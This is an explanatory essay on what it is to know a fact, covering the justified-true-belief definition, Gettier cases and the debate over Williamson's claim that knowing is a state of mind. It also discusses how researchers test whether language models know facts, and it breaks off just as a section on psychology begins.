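# Knowledge as a State of Mind or as an Established Theory: What It Is for a System to Know Something

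## What it means to ask whether a system knows something

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. If you type "What is the capital of Germany?", a current model will answer "Berlin", which is correct. People disagree about whether the model *knows* that Berlin is the capital, partly because they disagree about what knowing is. A correct answer may be enough, or the model may also have to believe what it outputs or have some good ground for it, and it isn't obvious that a program can do either.

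The question here is what it takes to know a fact, such as what the capital of Germany is. Philosophers call this propositional knowledge. They distinguish it from know-how, such as being able to cross Berlin by bicycle without getting lost, and from acquaintance, such as knowing Berlin from having lived there. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that know-how is a distinct kind of knowledge, and most philosophers long agreed, but in the last twenty years some have argued that knowing how to do something is really knowing a truth about how to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives an example that is difficult for this view. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too". The pupil believes it and so has a true answer to the question of how to swim, but might still be unable to swim. The usual reply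 is that the pupil has to grasp this truth in a practical way, a notion that critics find obscure. Knowing the capital of Germany doesn't raise this problem, because it is simply knowing a fact.

### The traditional definition and how it broke

Under the textbook definition, a person knows that something is so if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

Most philosophers take knowing to be a factive attitude, meaning one that can be held only toward truths. Many people were confident in 2016 that Hillary Clinton would win the US presidential election. She lost, so none of them knew that she would win, even if some of them said they did.

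The belief condition requires full belief, which is close to being sure. When Walter comes home to find that his house has burned down, he may say "I don't believe it", but he does believe it, since he goes on to phone his insurance company. A few philosophers have thought that people can know things without believing them. In Colin Radford's example, Albert takes a quiz on English history and thinks he is guessing, but he correctly gives 1603 as the year Queen Elizabeth died and gets most of the other questions right too. Radford concluded that Albert had learned these dates and never forgotten them, so he knows the answer even though he does not believe it. One can reply that Albert believes it without realising, or that he doesn't know it after all. The case for his knowing rests on his performance across the whole quiz, because the answer about Elizabeth alone would look like luck.

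The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses from knowledge. Suppose William flips a coin and, for no reason, firmly believes that it will land tails. If it does, his belief was true, but he did not know it would land tails. Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. Some look to the evidence inside the believer's mind. Others hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can cite a reason. A machine could more easily meet the condition on the second view, since a program can be reliable without having anything we would call evidence.

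The first people to spell this definition out were its twentieth-century critics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), which calls the common story that philosophers have held it since antiquity a "convenient fiction". Some philosophers also think that there is a weaker, everyday sense of "know" that needs no justification. If a teacher asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the right number seems to be however many answer "Vienna", whatever their reasons. Even this weak sense requires a true belief, so a language model that answers correctly doesn't necessarily know the answer. The teacher can infer beliefs from answers because everyone already grants that students have beliefs, but whether a program has them is part of what is in dispute.

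Edmund Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) damaged the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Gettier starts from two assumptions. The first is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The second is that if a person is justified in believing one claim, sees that another follows from it, and accepts the other for that reason, they are justified in believing that claim too.

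Suppose Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and ten minutes ago Smith counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore has strong evidence that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. From this he validly infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know how many he is carrying.

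Smith's conclusion is therefore true, he believes it, and his belief is justified because he validly inferred it from something he had strong evidence for. Yet he does not know it, because the coins that make it true are his own, and he based his belief on the coins of a man who will not get the job. According to the definition, meeting all three conditions is enough for knowledge, so this case refutes it. Philosophers now use "Gettier case" for any example in which a justified belief is true only by luck and so seems not to be knowledge. Such examples are much older than Gettier. Around the year 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described travellers who mistake a mirage for water and then happen to find water under a rock at that spot.

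The natural repair is to add a fourth condition, that the belief must not rest on any false step. This rules out Smith's belief, which he inferred from the falsehood that Jones would get the job, but it doesn't work in general. Suppose James sees what looks like a dog in a field and believes that there is a dog in the field. He is looking at a perfect robot dog, but a real dog is lying a few feet from it, out of his sight. James made no inference, so his belief rests on no false step. It is true and seems justified, but it still seems wrong to say that he knows. Decades of further repairs have produced no definition that most philosophers accept, and Timothy Williamson, among others, has concluded that the search for one was a mistake.

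### Three places to look in a language model

Applying any of this to a language model requires knowing roughly how the model works. It turns each token, which is a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current models, each layer contains attention heads, which combine numbers from different positions in the text, and a small network that transforms the result. The layer then adds what it has computed to its input and passes the sum on.

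After the last layer, the model converts the final list of numbers, *h*, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, written softmax(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are numbers the model learned in training. The program then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token. Training adjusts the model's numbers so that the token that really came next in the training text gets a higher probability. Developers usually then train the model further to answer questions rather than merely continue them.

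The text such a system produces is an unreliable basis for judging what it knows, though it is all most users ever see. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. The output can change with the wording of the question and with the rule for picking tokens. Because the program commits to one token at a time, it can produce a wrong answer even when the model assigned a higher probability to the correct one. A single correct answer is also limited evidence, because a model that knows where the Empire State Building is should treat "NYC" and "New York City" as equally good answers.

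One can instead look at the model's internal state, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. This state might contain information that never appears in the text, and Gekhman and colleagues report evidence that this happens.

The remaining option is to look at the pattern of answers over many questions. That pattern made Albert look like someone who knows his history, but it can also count against a system. In an example from *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024), a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Or a model may correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, then fail when asked who played their first gig there. It seems odd to say that a system knows a fact if it gets that fact wrong when the question is reworded. *Defining Knowledge*,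 which compares five philosophers' definitions of knowledge, cites a view that would explain the oddness. Crispin Sartwell holds that nobody has a belief in isolation, because a belief is what it is only within a system of beliefs. If he is right, no single answer could establish that a model believes anything, let alone that it knows.

### Knowing as completing a sentence

Machine-learning researchers have mostly proceeded without a settled philosophical account of knowledge. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) gave a definition that many others adopted. A model knows a fact if it correctly fills the gap in a sentence expressing that fact. For example, it knows that Dante was born in Florence if it correctly completes "Dante was born in ___". They took facts from existing databases, wrote one sentence template by hand for each relation ("[S]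 was born in [O]"), and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. The model scored if it ranked the right word first.

The best model tested was the larger version of BERT, a 2018 model that fills gaps anywhere in a sentence. On facts from Wikidata, a public database, it ranked the right word first 32.3 per cent of the time, averaged over 41 relations. It did about as well as a conventional system that extracted facts from sentences known to contain them.

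Petroni and colleagues compared that figure with a baseline that used no sentence and ranked words by how often they were the answer for the relation in question. It scored 22 per cent, though nobody would say that a frequency list knows where people were born. For relations in which many subjects pair with many objects, BERT scored only slightly higher than the list, at 24.3 per cent against about 22. For one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital, BERT scored 74.5 per cent and the list under 2, so BERT had certainly picked up something there that frequency alone can't supply.

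What the model had learned is less clear. Petroni and colleagues argued that their scores were a lower bound on what the models know, because other wordings of a template would sometimes have done better. But the scores could also overstate what a model knows. They acknowledged that BERT's success did not mean that it succeeded "for the right reasons", since it could have learned which names tend to occur near which other names. This worry is similar to the one about Smith and his coins, in that the answer is right, but perhaps not because of anything that ought to count as knowing it.

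Under this definition, whether a model knows something also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the model. Given "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", BERT ranked Rome first and Florence, the right answer, second, giving each a probability of about one in six. If the right word must come first, BERT does not know where Conti was born. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) allows a looser rule, under which a model knows Tiger Woods's age "@3" if the right number is among its top three completions. By that rule, BERT does know where Conti was born.

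Researchers continued this practice with models newer than those it was made for. In their 2024 survey of the field, *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues count a model as mastering a piece of knowledge if it correctly answers the corresponding question. That same year, Fierro and colleagues complained that language researchers used the word "knowledge" "somewhat haphazardly".

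In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard. They asked each model four questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, two in the direction in which the source text states the fact and two in reverse, and collected eight answers to each question. A model knows a fact only if more than half of its gradable answers to each of the four questions are correct. It merely encodes the fact, in their terms, if it can supply it when given the original Wikipedia passage leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent when they had to answer without first generating intermediate reasoning. In this work, then, passing a completion test similar to the 2019 one is evidence only that a model has stored a fact, and a good share of the facts that pass do not count as known.

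Even the stricter test defines knowing by correct answers, although it requires more of them. Two accounts of knowledge cast doubt on defining it by correct answers at all.

Williamson defends the state-of-mind account, on which knowing is itself a mental state, like believing and wanting, but a subject can know only truths. He rejects the view that knowing is a belief plus further conditions met by the world outside the mind.

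On the theory account, to know a fact is to have it as part of an established theory that guides action. An established, or mature, theory is a connected body of claims that has survived serious tests, that predicts successfully, and that people rely on in practice. This account is a reconstruction from several philosophers' work, not the doctrine of any one of them.

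## Knowing as a state of mind: Williamson's argument and its critics

Most philosophers accept that knowing involves a state of mind, because they think that people believe what they know, and believing is a state of mind. Timothy Williamson makes a stronger claim. In *Is Knowing a State of Mind?* (1995), and at greater length in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he argues that for each proposition *p* there is a state of mind that is necessary and sufficient for knowing *p*. A proposition is anything that can be true or false, such as that it is raining. On Williamson's view, nobody knows that it is raining without being in a particular state of mind, and anyone in that state knows that it is raining, whatever else is true.

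The word "sufficient" is controversial. On the usual view, no state of mind is sufficient for knowing that it is raining, because it must also be raining, and the weather is not part of anyone's mind. Williamson agrees that nobody can know that it is raining unless it is. He concludes that there is a state of mind that people can be in only when it is raining.

Williamson thinks we should start by assuming that knowing is a state of mind. *A State of Mind*, the opening chapter of his book, argues that we learn what "mental" means from examples, such as fearing or imagining that something is so. Regretting and remembering seem to be the same kind of thing, although a person can regret or remember that something happened only if it did. It would be strange if fearing were a state of mind and regretting were not. Someone who wants to exclude knowing therefore has to find a feature that states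 of mind have and knowing lacks, and most of the dispute is over whether anyone has found one.

### The most general factive stative attitude

Williamson describes knowing as the most general factive stative attitude. An attitude, in this sense, is a relation between a person and a proposition that the person must grasp. Someone who has never heard of chess can watch Olga playing chess, but he can't see *that* Olga is playing chess.

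Seeing that something is so and remembering that it was so are factive, just as knowing is. If it isn't raining, you don't see that it is raining, even if the window looks wet. English can mark this with a small change in wording. "She heard that the volcano was erupting" may be true even if all she heard was a false report, but "She could hear that the volcano was erupting" is true only if it was erupting.

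"Stative" means that the attitude is a state, not a process. Grammar gives a rough test for this. We say "She is proving that there are infinitely many primes", but not "She is knowing that there are infinitely many primes". Forgetting is factive, but it is a process, so it isn't stative.

Knowing is the most general of these attitudes, just as being coloured is the most general colour property. Anything red or green is coloured, and anything coloured has some more specific colour. Similarly, if you see that it is raining or remember that it rained yesterday, you know it. And if you know something, you know it in some specific way, even if English has no word for it.

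Williamson doesn't count believing truly as a factive attitude. If he did, this description would imply that everyone with a true belief has knowledge, which is false. He counts only attitudes whose names don't get their meaning from the meanings of their parts, and "believes truly" gets its meaning from "believes" and "truly". The only mental part of believing truly is the believing, which doesn't guarantee truth.

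Williamson adds that a non-mental state can lie between two mental ones. Knowing that it is raining implies having a true belief that it is, which implies believing that it is, and on his view only the middle state is non-mental. Similarly, being an equilateral triangle implies being a triangle whose sides look equal to the human eye, which implies being a triangle. The middle property is not geometrical, because it depends on human eyesight.

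Pérez Otero (2018), in *El dominio de lo mental en la filosofía de Williamson*, objects that this way of drawing the boundary around the mental puts implausible restrictions on how people could use concepts. The worry is understandable. Suppose the members of a community learn from examples a single simple word for having a true belief. It would be surprising if that gave them a new state of mind. Williamson can reply that the word, whatever its grammar, would still stand for a belief plus a fact about the world, and that knowing can't be broken down this way. But then the grammatical test isn't enough to show that knowing is a state of mind, and he needs a separate argument that it can't be broken down.

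Other critics propose factive states that are not knowledge. Suppose Nora is watching the rain, but a doctor has wrongly told her that her medicine will make her hallucinate rain, so she stops believing that it is raining. Some philosophers hold that Nora still sees that it is raining but doesn't know it. If so, knowing isn't the most general factive state. Williamson replies that Nora sees a situation in which it is raining, but does not see *that* it is raining, because she doesn't know what she is looking at. She is like the man watching Olga, except that her difficulty is distrust of her eyes rather than a missing concept. Williamson likewise holds that someone who remembers a rainy afternoon but has good reason to think she imagined it does not remember that it rained.

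The reply is consistent, but it implies that whether Nora sees that it is raining depends on what the doctor told her, even though nothing about her eyes or the rain has changed. It will not persuade people who find it natural to say that she sees that it is raining but refuses to believe it.

### A state of mind that is not inside the head

The phrase "state of mind" suggests something inside a person, which is not what Williamson means. The following three claims can't all be true:

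1. Knowing that it is raining is a state of mind.
2. A person's internal physical state settles which states of mind she is in.
3. Two people can be in exactly the same internal physical state although only one of them knows that it is raining.

Claim 3 is hard to deny. Suppose one woman looks out of her window at rain, while another looks at an elaborate hoax that has exactly the same effect on her brain. The second woman believes that it is raining, but she doesn't know it, because it isn't. Internalists, who accept claim 2, therefore reject claim 1, while Williamson rejects claim 2. On his view, the two women are in different states of mind, although nobody could find the difference by examining their brains. If he is right, a system's internal state alone doesn't generally determine whether it knows something about the world, which matters to anyone who hopes to find knowledge inside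 a language model.

Two people can be alike inside and differ in knowledge even if they both have true beliefs. Suppose James sees a robot dog in a field and believes that there is a dog in the field. He is right, because there is a real dog elsewhere in the field. A man with a brain exactly like his could be looking at a real dog in the next field. Both men would be right that there is a dog in their field, but only the second would know it.

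This leads to the objection that knowing is not a state of mind, because people can always tell which states of mind they are in but can't always tell whether they know something. Williamson accepts that people can't always tell whether they know something. Just after Lincoln's death, a well-informed citizen who had not heard the news no longer knew that Lincoln was President, but he reasonably thought that he knew. Williamson (2015) points out in *Knowledge and belief* that people who once believed that the earth was flat also believed that they knew it, and they were wrong about that as well.

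But Williamson denies that people can always tell what state of mind they are in. A man may think he doesn't care who wins a match, then realize from his disappointment that he was hoping one side would win. A member of a sect may sincerely say he believes the world will end next year, then notice that he is unwilling to cash in his pension. If people can hope or believe something without realizing it, it is no objection to Williamson's thesis that they can also know something without realizing it. Williamson also thinks that someone can know something without being in a position to know that she knows it, though he says those cases involve more delicate issues. He still accepts that people usually have a kind of access to their own knowledge that they don't have to other people's.

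Williamson uses this view to answer an old argument for scepticism. The sceptic says that you could be in exactly the same state of mind while some deception made your beliefs false. You would know nothing about the world then, so the sceptic concludes that you know nothing about it now. Williamson accepts that people in exactly the same state of mind know the same things. But the sceptic has only described someone who can't tell her situation from yours, and if knowing is a state of mind, her state of mind differs from yours whether or not she can tell. Williamson claims that this removes one reason for giving up ordinary beliefs, not that it would rescue anyone who has already given them up.

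### What the failed definitions show

Williamson has an explanation for why the search for a definition of knowledge failed: philosophers were trying to build a mental concept out of parts that are not all mental. The argument runs as follows:

1. The concept *knows* is a mental concept.
2. A concept made by joining others with "and" is purely mental only if each of the others is.
3. The usual definitions of knowledge join *believes* with *true*, and *true* is not a mental concept.
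4. So none of the usual definitions captures the concept *knows*.

An internalist will reject premise 1, so the argument can't by itself show that knowing is mental. The history of attempts to define knowledge is meant to add support. If claim 4 is correct, we should expect people to keep finding counterexamples to new definitions, as they have since 1963.

Williamson also thinks we had no good reason to expect a definition of knowledge. We may suppose that everything that knows also believes, but it doesn't follow that we can add something to belief and get knowledge. Everything red is coloured, but the only thing we can add to "coloured" to get "red" is something that already mentions red. Nor does a nearly correct definition give us good reason to expect an exact one. Nearly always, x is y's parent if and only if x is an ancestor of y but not of any of y's ancestors. As Williamson points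 out, this fails only in unusual cases of incest, such as when a man has a son with his own daughter, yet no definition in terms of ancestry alone avoids the problem.

Adam Leite, a critic of the thesis, denies that the failure of definitions shows that knowing is a purely mental state. The inference does have a gap, which Williamson more or less points out himself when he allows that people could learn a simple concept from examples of something complex. *Knows* could therefore resist definition even if knowing were a mixture of belief and facts about the world. "Cause" has resisted definition too, as Williamson notes, and nobody concludes that causing is a state of mind. The failed definitions remove one reason for thinking that knowing must be a mixture, but Williamson needs other arguments to show that it isn't one.

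### From what people believe to how they hold it

One of them starts from content externalism, a view many philosophers already accept, which holds that what people believe depends partly on their surroundings and not only on what is inside them. Imagine a world just like ours except that instead of tigers it contains schmigers, which look like tigers but have different ancestors and are different inside. Your exact duplicate in that world says "There are tigers" just as you do. If he believed that there are tigers, he would be wrong. But he doesn't seem to be making any mistake that you aren't making, since neither of you could tell a tiger from a schmiger. So his belief must be a different one, which is true if there are schmigers, even though the two of you are the same inside.

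Williamson uses it to defend his own thesis:

1. Believing that there are tigers depends partly on the believer's surroundings.
2. Believing that there are tigers is still a state of mind.
3. So something can depend on a person's surroundings and be a state of mind.
4. So it is no objection to calling knowing a state of mind that it depends on the knower's surroundings.

Someone can accept the first three claims and still resist the fourth. In the tiger case, the surroundings affect *what* the duplicate believes, but he holds his belief in the same way you hold yours. With knowing, the surroundings are supposed to affect the attitude itself. A person might therefore accept that the surroundings help determine the content of a mental state but deny that they help determine the attitude.

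Elizabeth Fricker has opposed Williamson's thesis, most fully in *Is Knowing a State of Mind? The Case Against* (2009). According to Williamson, she had earlier suggested that the mental part of knowing is rational belief, in which case the rest would depend on the world. He tests such ideas by what they require. If an attitude is all that is mental in knowing *p*, then whenever a person has that attitude to *p*, it must be possible for someone to be in exactly the same total state of mind and know *p*.

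Plain belief fails the test. Someone could believe that 79 + 89 = 158, but nobody in any state of mind could know it, since the sum is 168. True belief also fails. A man may correctly believe that garlic is healthy for reasons so confused that nobody who shared his whole state of mind could know it. Rational belief does better because it excludes cases like his.

Williamson has two cases against rational belief. In one, you believe that your lottery ticket will lose because its chance of winning is one in a million. You don't know that it will lose, and neither would anyone else in your state of mind, because their belief would rest on the same odds. So if Fricker's suggestion is right, your belief is not rational. Yet it doesn't seem irrational, unless one already thinks that a rational belief has to be fit to count as knowledge. In that case, one has used knowledge to explain rationality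 rather than using rationality to explain knowledge.

In his other case, you seem to see a dog barking, and you reason "That dog is barking, so a dog is barking." But the dog is an illusion, so "that dog" refers to nothing. According to many content externalists, you therefore have no belief about that dog, only the illusion of having one. Anyone in exactly your state of mind would also lack that belief, so they would have no premise from which to know that a dog is barking. By the test, then, you do not rationally believe that a dog is barking, even though there may be nothing wrong with your thinking. Since rational belief here depends on whether there is a dog, Williamson sees no reason why knowing should not also depend on the world.

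It is less clear how much these cases prove. Many people would say that you should be almost certain the lottery ticket will lose, but shouldn't flatly believe it. If they are right, the lottery case is no counterexample. The dog case depends on a strong form of content externalism, which holds that thoughts about particular things require those things to exist. An internalist about attitudes might reject that form while accepting what was said about tigers. Williamson himself says only that, unless we already accept internalism, we have no reason to expect the search for an inner part of knowing to succeed. Leite rejects this argument too, and thinks that working through it leads to a good argument that knowing is *not* purely mental.

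Still, some knowledge looks wholly mental even by internalist standards. If someone is directly aware that she is in pain, she knows that she is in pain, and anyone who shared her state of mind would know the same about themselves. Likewise, someone who grasps a proof that 79 + 89 = 168 knows that it is true. So internalists need to defend the claim that knowledge of the external world requires something outside the mind, not that all knowledge does.

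### Recombining the inside and the outside

Williamson's most ambitious argument is meant to show that knowing can't be an inner condition plus an outer one. An inner condition is one that depends only on a person's internal physical state at the time, and an outer condition is one that depends only on the state of her surroundings. He calls a condition composite if it consists of an inner condition and an outer condition holding together, and prime if it does not. (His own words for inner and outer are "narrow" and "environmental".)

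Suppose that knowing *p* is composite, so that a person knows *p* if and only if an inner condition *I* and an outer condition *O* both hold. Take two situations, A and B, in which she knows *p*. Let C be a situation in which she is internally as she is in A and her surroundings are as they are in B. *I* held in A and depends only on what is inside her, so it holds in C. *O* held in B and depends only on what is outside her, so it also holds in C. She must therefore know *p* in C. If she does not know *p* in C for some choice of A and B, then knowing *p* is not composite.

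Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, list six states to which Williamson applies this argument. One is knowing from testimony that an election was rigged. For example, in case A, a clerk and a journalist both tell Maria that the election was rigged. The clerk is honest and saw it happen, while the journalist made the story up and is right by luck. Maria trusts the clerk and ignores the journalist, so she knows about the rigging. In case B, the journalist is the honest witness and the clerk made the story up. Maria trusts the journalist and ignores the clerk, so she knows in this case too.

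In C, Maria's internal state is the same as in A, so she trusts the clerk. But her surroundings are the same as in B, where the clerk is making up the story that the election was rigged. The story happens to be true, so Maria's belief is true, but she doesn't know the election was rigged because she is relying on a lie that was right by luck. Knowing about the rigging is therefore prime.

Williamson argues that ordinary belief is prime too, which would make it hard for an internalist to count primeness against knowing. Magnus and Cohen quote his example. In case A, tigers live in the mountains and schmigers in the jungle. A traveller has met both but remembers only the mountain animals, and she believes that tigers growl. In case B, the animals have swapped homes and she remembers only the jungle animals, so again she believes that tigers growl. In case C, she remembers the mountain animals,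 as in A, but those animals are schmigers, as in B. She believes that schmigers growl and has no belief about tigers. So believing that tigers growl, like knowing, is not an inner condition plus an outer one.

Magnus and Cohen accept that belief is prime in this sense, but object that this doesn't matter, because the argument works only against accounts on which the inner and outer parts can vary independently. On an account they take from Jerry Fodor and others, to believe that tigers growl is to have a representation in your head that plays a certain role there, and for *that same representation* to mean that tigers growl. The outer part refers back to the inner one. In B the traveller's representation comes from her encounters with tigers, and in C it comes from her encounters with schmigers. B and C therefore differ in the outer respect relevant to the account, so the recombination does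 not refute it.

An internalist can say the same about Maria. She knows about the rigging if she believes it happened and *that belief* comes from an honest witness, as it does in B but not in C. Anthony Brueckner made a similar point about knowledge in 2002, and Leite also rejects the argument from primeness. According to Magnus and Cohen, Williamson concedes that the argument doesn't work against accounts whose parts are connected in this way. He replies that such accounts help his opponents only if the inner part alone is good enough to explain what people do.

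The recombination argument rules out the simple view that you could list the facts inside Maria and the facts outside her separately and add them up to get knowledge. Few philosophers who think of knowledge as a kind of belief need that view. They need the inner part to matter more than the whole, and whether it does seems the right question for the dispute to turn to.

### The burglar who searches all night

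Many philosophers think it does, because they think that what makes people act has to be inside them. If a man runs because he believes that there is a tiger ahead, he would run just the same if there were no tiger. Saying that he *knew* there was a tiger seems to add nothing. Williamson disagrees, and gives the example of a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house, even though staying longer makes him more likely to be caught. A reasonable explanation is that he knew when he entered the house that there was a diamond in it.

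Suppose we say only that he truly believed there was a diamond in the house. That is a worse explanation, because it leaves open a possibility in which he would probably have left early. Perhaps someone had told him that there was a diamond under the bed, when the only diamond was in a drawer. He would have looked under the bed, found nothing, concluded that there was no diamond, and gone home. A burglar who knows that there is a diamond is not relying on a falsehood like that. Williamson's claim is that, given suitable background conditions,

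P(he searches all night | he enters knowing that there is a diamond) > P(he searches all night | he enters truly believing it but not knowing it).

If we assume that everyone who knows something also truly believes it, then burglars with true beliefs include both those who know and those who truly believe without knowing. Their probability of searching all night lies between the figures for these two groups, and so below the figure for burglars who know. If, for example, the probability is 0.9 for burglars who know and 0.3 for true believers who don't, and half of the true believers know, then the probability given true belief is 0.6. So if we replace "knew" with "truly believed", the explanation gives the search a lower probability.

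One might reply that this burglar's true belief *was* his knowledge, so it had the same effects whatever we call it. Williamson answers that he is comparing general states, which many people can be in. Some people truly believe that there is a diamond but don't know it, and the question is whether knowledge or true belief better explains why somebody searched.

An internalist might look for something better than true belief that still isn't knowledge. A true belief that doesn't depend on any falsehood would avoid the problem with the bed. But Williamson says the house could contain misleading evidence, such as (to fill in the example) a forged receipt for the diamond's sale. If evidence the burglar hasn't yet seen keeps him from knowing that the diamond is there, he may find that evidence and give up. Stubbornness would keep him searching, but people who know something often aren't stubborn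 about it, and they needn't be certain of it either. Williamson thinks that for any substitute that differs from knowing, we can look for a case in which the difference affects what the person does, though he admits he can't prove that there always is one.

McGlynn (2008), in *Does Knowing Figure Ineliminably in Causal Explanations?*, argues that this begs the question. Someone who thinks that knowledge isn't needed to explain action has no reason to grant that every difference between knowing and some substitute affects behaviour. He also suggests a difference that doesn't affect it. Williamson holds that people know something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it, a requirement that philosophers call safety. A burglar might be confident, right, and not relying on anything false, but still could easily have been wrong. McGlynn sees no reason for him to leave any earlier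 than a burglar who knows, since they differ only in what might have happened, and that doesn't affect when they leave.

A commenter replied that when a belief is unsafe, something makes it so, such as evidence that the person has ignored, and that thing will often affect how long he stays. McGlynn answered with a case from Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh. A man drinks pure water and judges that it is pure, but the woman next to him would have poisoned it with a tasteless toxin if she had not just won the lottery. His belief could easily have been false, though nothing is wrong in his actual situation. But Neta and Rohrbaugh think that the man *knows* that the water is pure, and use the case to argue that knowledge doesn't have to be safe. If they are right, a burglar in a similar position also knows, and McGlynn has not found a difference between knowing and a substitute. The objection therefore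 works against Williamson, who requires safety, but it wouldn't work against someone who held the rest of his view without that requirement.

Magnus and Cohen make a different objection. They discuss three similar examples from Williamson. In one, a man knocks on your door while you hide inside, hoping that he will go away. Williamson thinks the man is more likely to take offence when you don't answer if he knows you are in than if he only has a true belief that you are.

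Magnus and Cohen argue that if the man still thinks you are in after you fail to answer, he will be just as offended whether he knows it or merely believes it. If he started out equally confident in either case, your silence should discourage him equally. The one difference is that he may think back over how he came to believe you were in. If he merely believes it, he may find a mistake in his reasoning and change his mind, but if he knows it, there is no such mistake to find. So they agree that knowing can make offence more likely, on some plausible further assumptions. But for knowing to be more closely *correlated* with his taking offence than true belief is, the difference in the likelihood of offence between knowing and merely believing truly has to be large compared with the difference between merely believing truly and not believing truly at all. They see no way to tell whether it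 is without making up precise probabilities.

Their main point is that we don't need knowledge even if the gap is large. If the man at the door has a true belief that will survive scrutiny, he will be just as offended as a man who knows, and we can describe his belief without mentioning knowledge. The burglar seems no different. If his true belief will survive an empty space under the bed and whatever else he finds, he will go on searching whether he knows or not. This kind of belief might even predict his behaviour better than knowledge does, because people can lose knowledge. A burglar who knew there was a diamond could forget it, or be taken in by the forged receipt. Magnus and Cohen allow that Williamson could switch to knowledge that will survive scrutiny, but they see no reason to prefer this to true belief that will survive it.

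One objection is that "a belief that will survive" describes a belief by what happens to it later, so it's no surprise that the description predicts what happens later. Magnus and Cohen reply that the belief survives before the man gets angry, so its survival can still help explain his anger. Besides, the belief survives because of features it already has at the door, which they leave to a future account of why beliefs persist. Williamson could say that any such account will run into the same trouble as the definitions of knowledge. But an account of persistence doesn't have to fit all and only the cases of knowledge, and it can include stubborn people, who also stay all night.

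The burglar example does show that when we explain someone's action by saying he knew something, we often convey more than that he had a true belief. We also convey that his grounds for the belief were unlikely to be undermined as soon as he acted on it. But one can accept this and still think that the burglar keeps searching because he has such grounds, not because he knows.

### The examinee who thinks he is guessing

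If Albert, the quiz-taker in Radford's example, knows that Elizabeth died in 1603 without believing it, then knowledge doesn't require belief, and the usual definition is wrong. This wouldn't be a problem for Williamson, whose description of knowing doesn't mention belief. He can accept that knowing always involves believing or that it sometimes doesn't.

Williamson takes neither side with much confidence. He says it is not obviously a misuse of English to say that a similar examinee knows the date of Agincourt without believing it. But if her teacher had taught her the wrong dates and she repeated them just as hesitantly, she would seem to be in a state at least somewhat like believing them. She is presumably in a similar state when the dates are right. He concludes that it's not very clear whether she knows and not very clear whether she believes, so the case is no clear counterexample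 to the claim that people believe what they know.

To explain this, Williamson suggests that believing something is, roughly, treating it as if you knew it, which reverses the traditional view that knowing is a special kind of believing. In particular, believing something means being ready to rely on it when you decide what to do. Someone who believes in a god by a leap of faith, while admitting that she doesn't know there is one, counts as a believer because she relies on there being a god in her reasoning. A hungry animal that wants there to be food doesn't thereby believe that there is food, since it doesn't act on that assumption. Albert would hardly bet his savings on 1603, so he doesn't clearly believe it. For the same reason, according to Williamson, he doesn't clearly know it either.

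This last step is open to question. Radford argued that Albert knows because of where his answers come from and how often they are right, and neither changes when he declines to bet. Williamson can take the source into account, because he allows that a person may be able to enter some states of mind only in a certain way. Nobody remembers that Elizabeth died in 1603 unless they learned it at some point. So Albert may well be remembering that she did, and on Williamson's account remembering is a way of knowing. If he is, he knows something without being able to tell that he knows it. That fits what Williamson says about self-knowledge better than his doubts about whether Albert knows.

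### Williamson's later view

More than twenty years after the book, Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, still thinks knowledge can't be analysed. He argues that if people had one of the complicated definitions of "know" stored in their heads, the word would be almost unusable. But he makes clear that the lack of an analysis was never enough to put knowledge at the centre of epistemology. He thinks hardly any interesting word has an analysis, and someone could give up on defining knowledge and still hold that what matters most is whether beliefs are justified, even if they are false. He now says he cares most about "anti-conjunctivism", the view that we can't understand knowing as believing plus other conditions that are more basic than knowing.

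Williamson traces part of his conviction to earlier work on telling things apart. To tell two rods apart by length is to come to know that they differ in length, so you can't do it if, for all you know, they are the same length. If they really are the same length, nobody can tell them apart by length, though someone may think she has. But if telling them apart took only rational belief, someone who rationally but wrongly believed that two equal rods differ in length would count as having told them apart. To avoid this, we need an attitude that nobody can have to a falsehood.

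One could get the same result by talking about rational *true* belief. Williamson considers this and dismisses it as the kind of patch that philosophers kept adding to their definitions of knowledge. Someone who thinks that knowing is partly mental and partly not will be less bothered by the patch, since belief plus truth is such a mixture. The argument shows that an account of telling things apart needs a factive attitude, but not that this attitude is a state of mind.

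Williamson also recalls that when he presented these ideas in New Mexico in 1994, one philosopher exclaimed that he would give up philosophy if he thought Williamson was right that knowledge is unanalysable. A professor of English literature seemed to wonder why anyone would bother to argue for something so obvious. Williamson sympathised with the literature professor. He thinks it is common sense that knowing is a state of mind, though he admits that this doesn't prove it. Whether people actually think about knowledge this way is a question for psychology, and *Knowledge is a mental state (at least sometimes)* defends the thesis partly on the ground that the brain sometimes treats knowledge as a mental state.

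## How people tell who knows what

Psychologists who study how people understand one another usually list knowledge among the states of mind that people attribute to others, along with beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings. Most philosophers give much the same list but leave out knowledge. Jennifer Nagel (2011) argues in *Knowledge as a mental state* that the philosophers are wrong to omit it.

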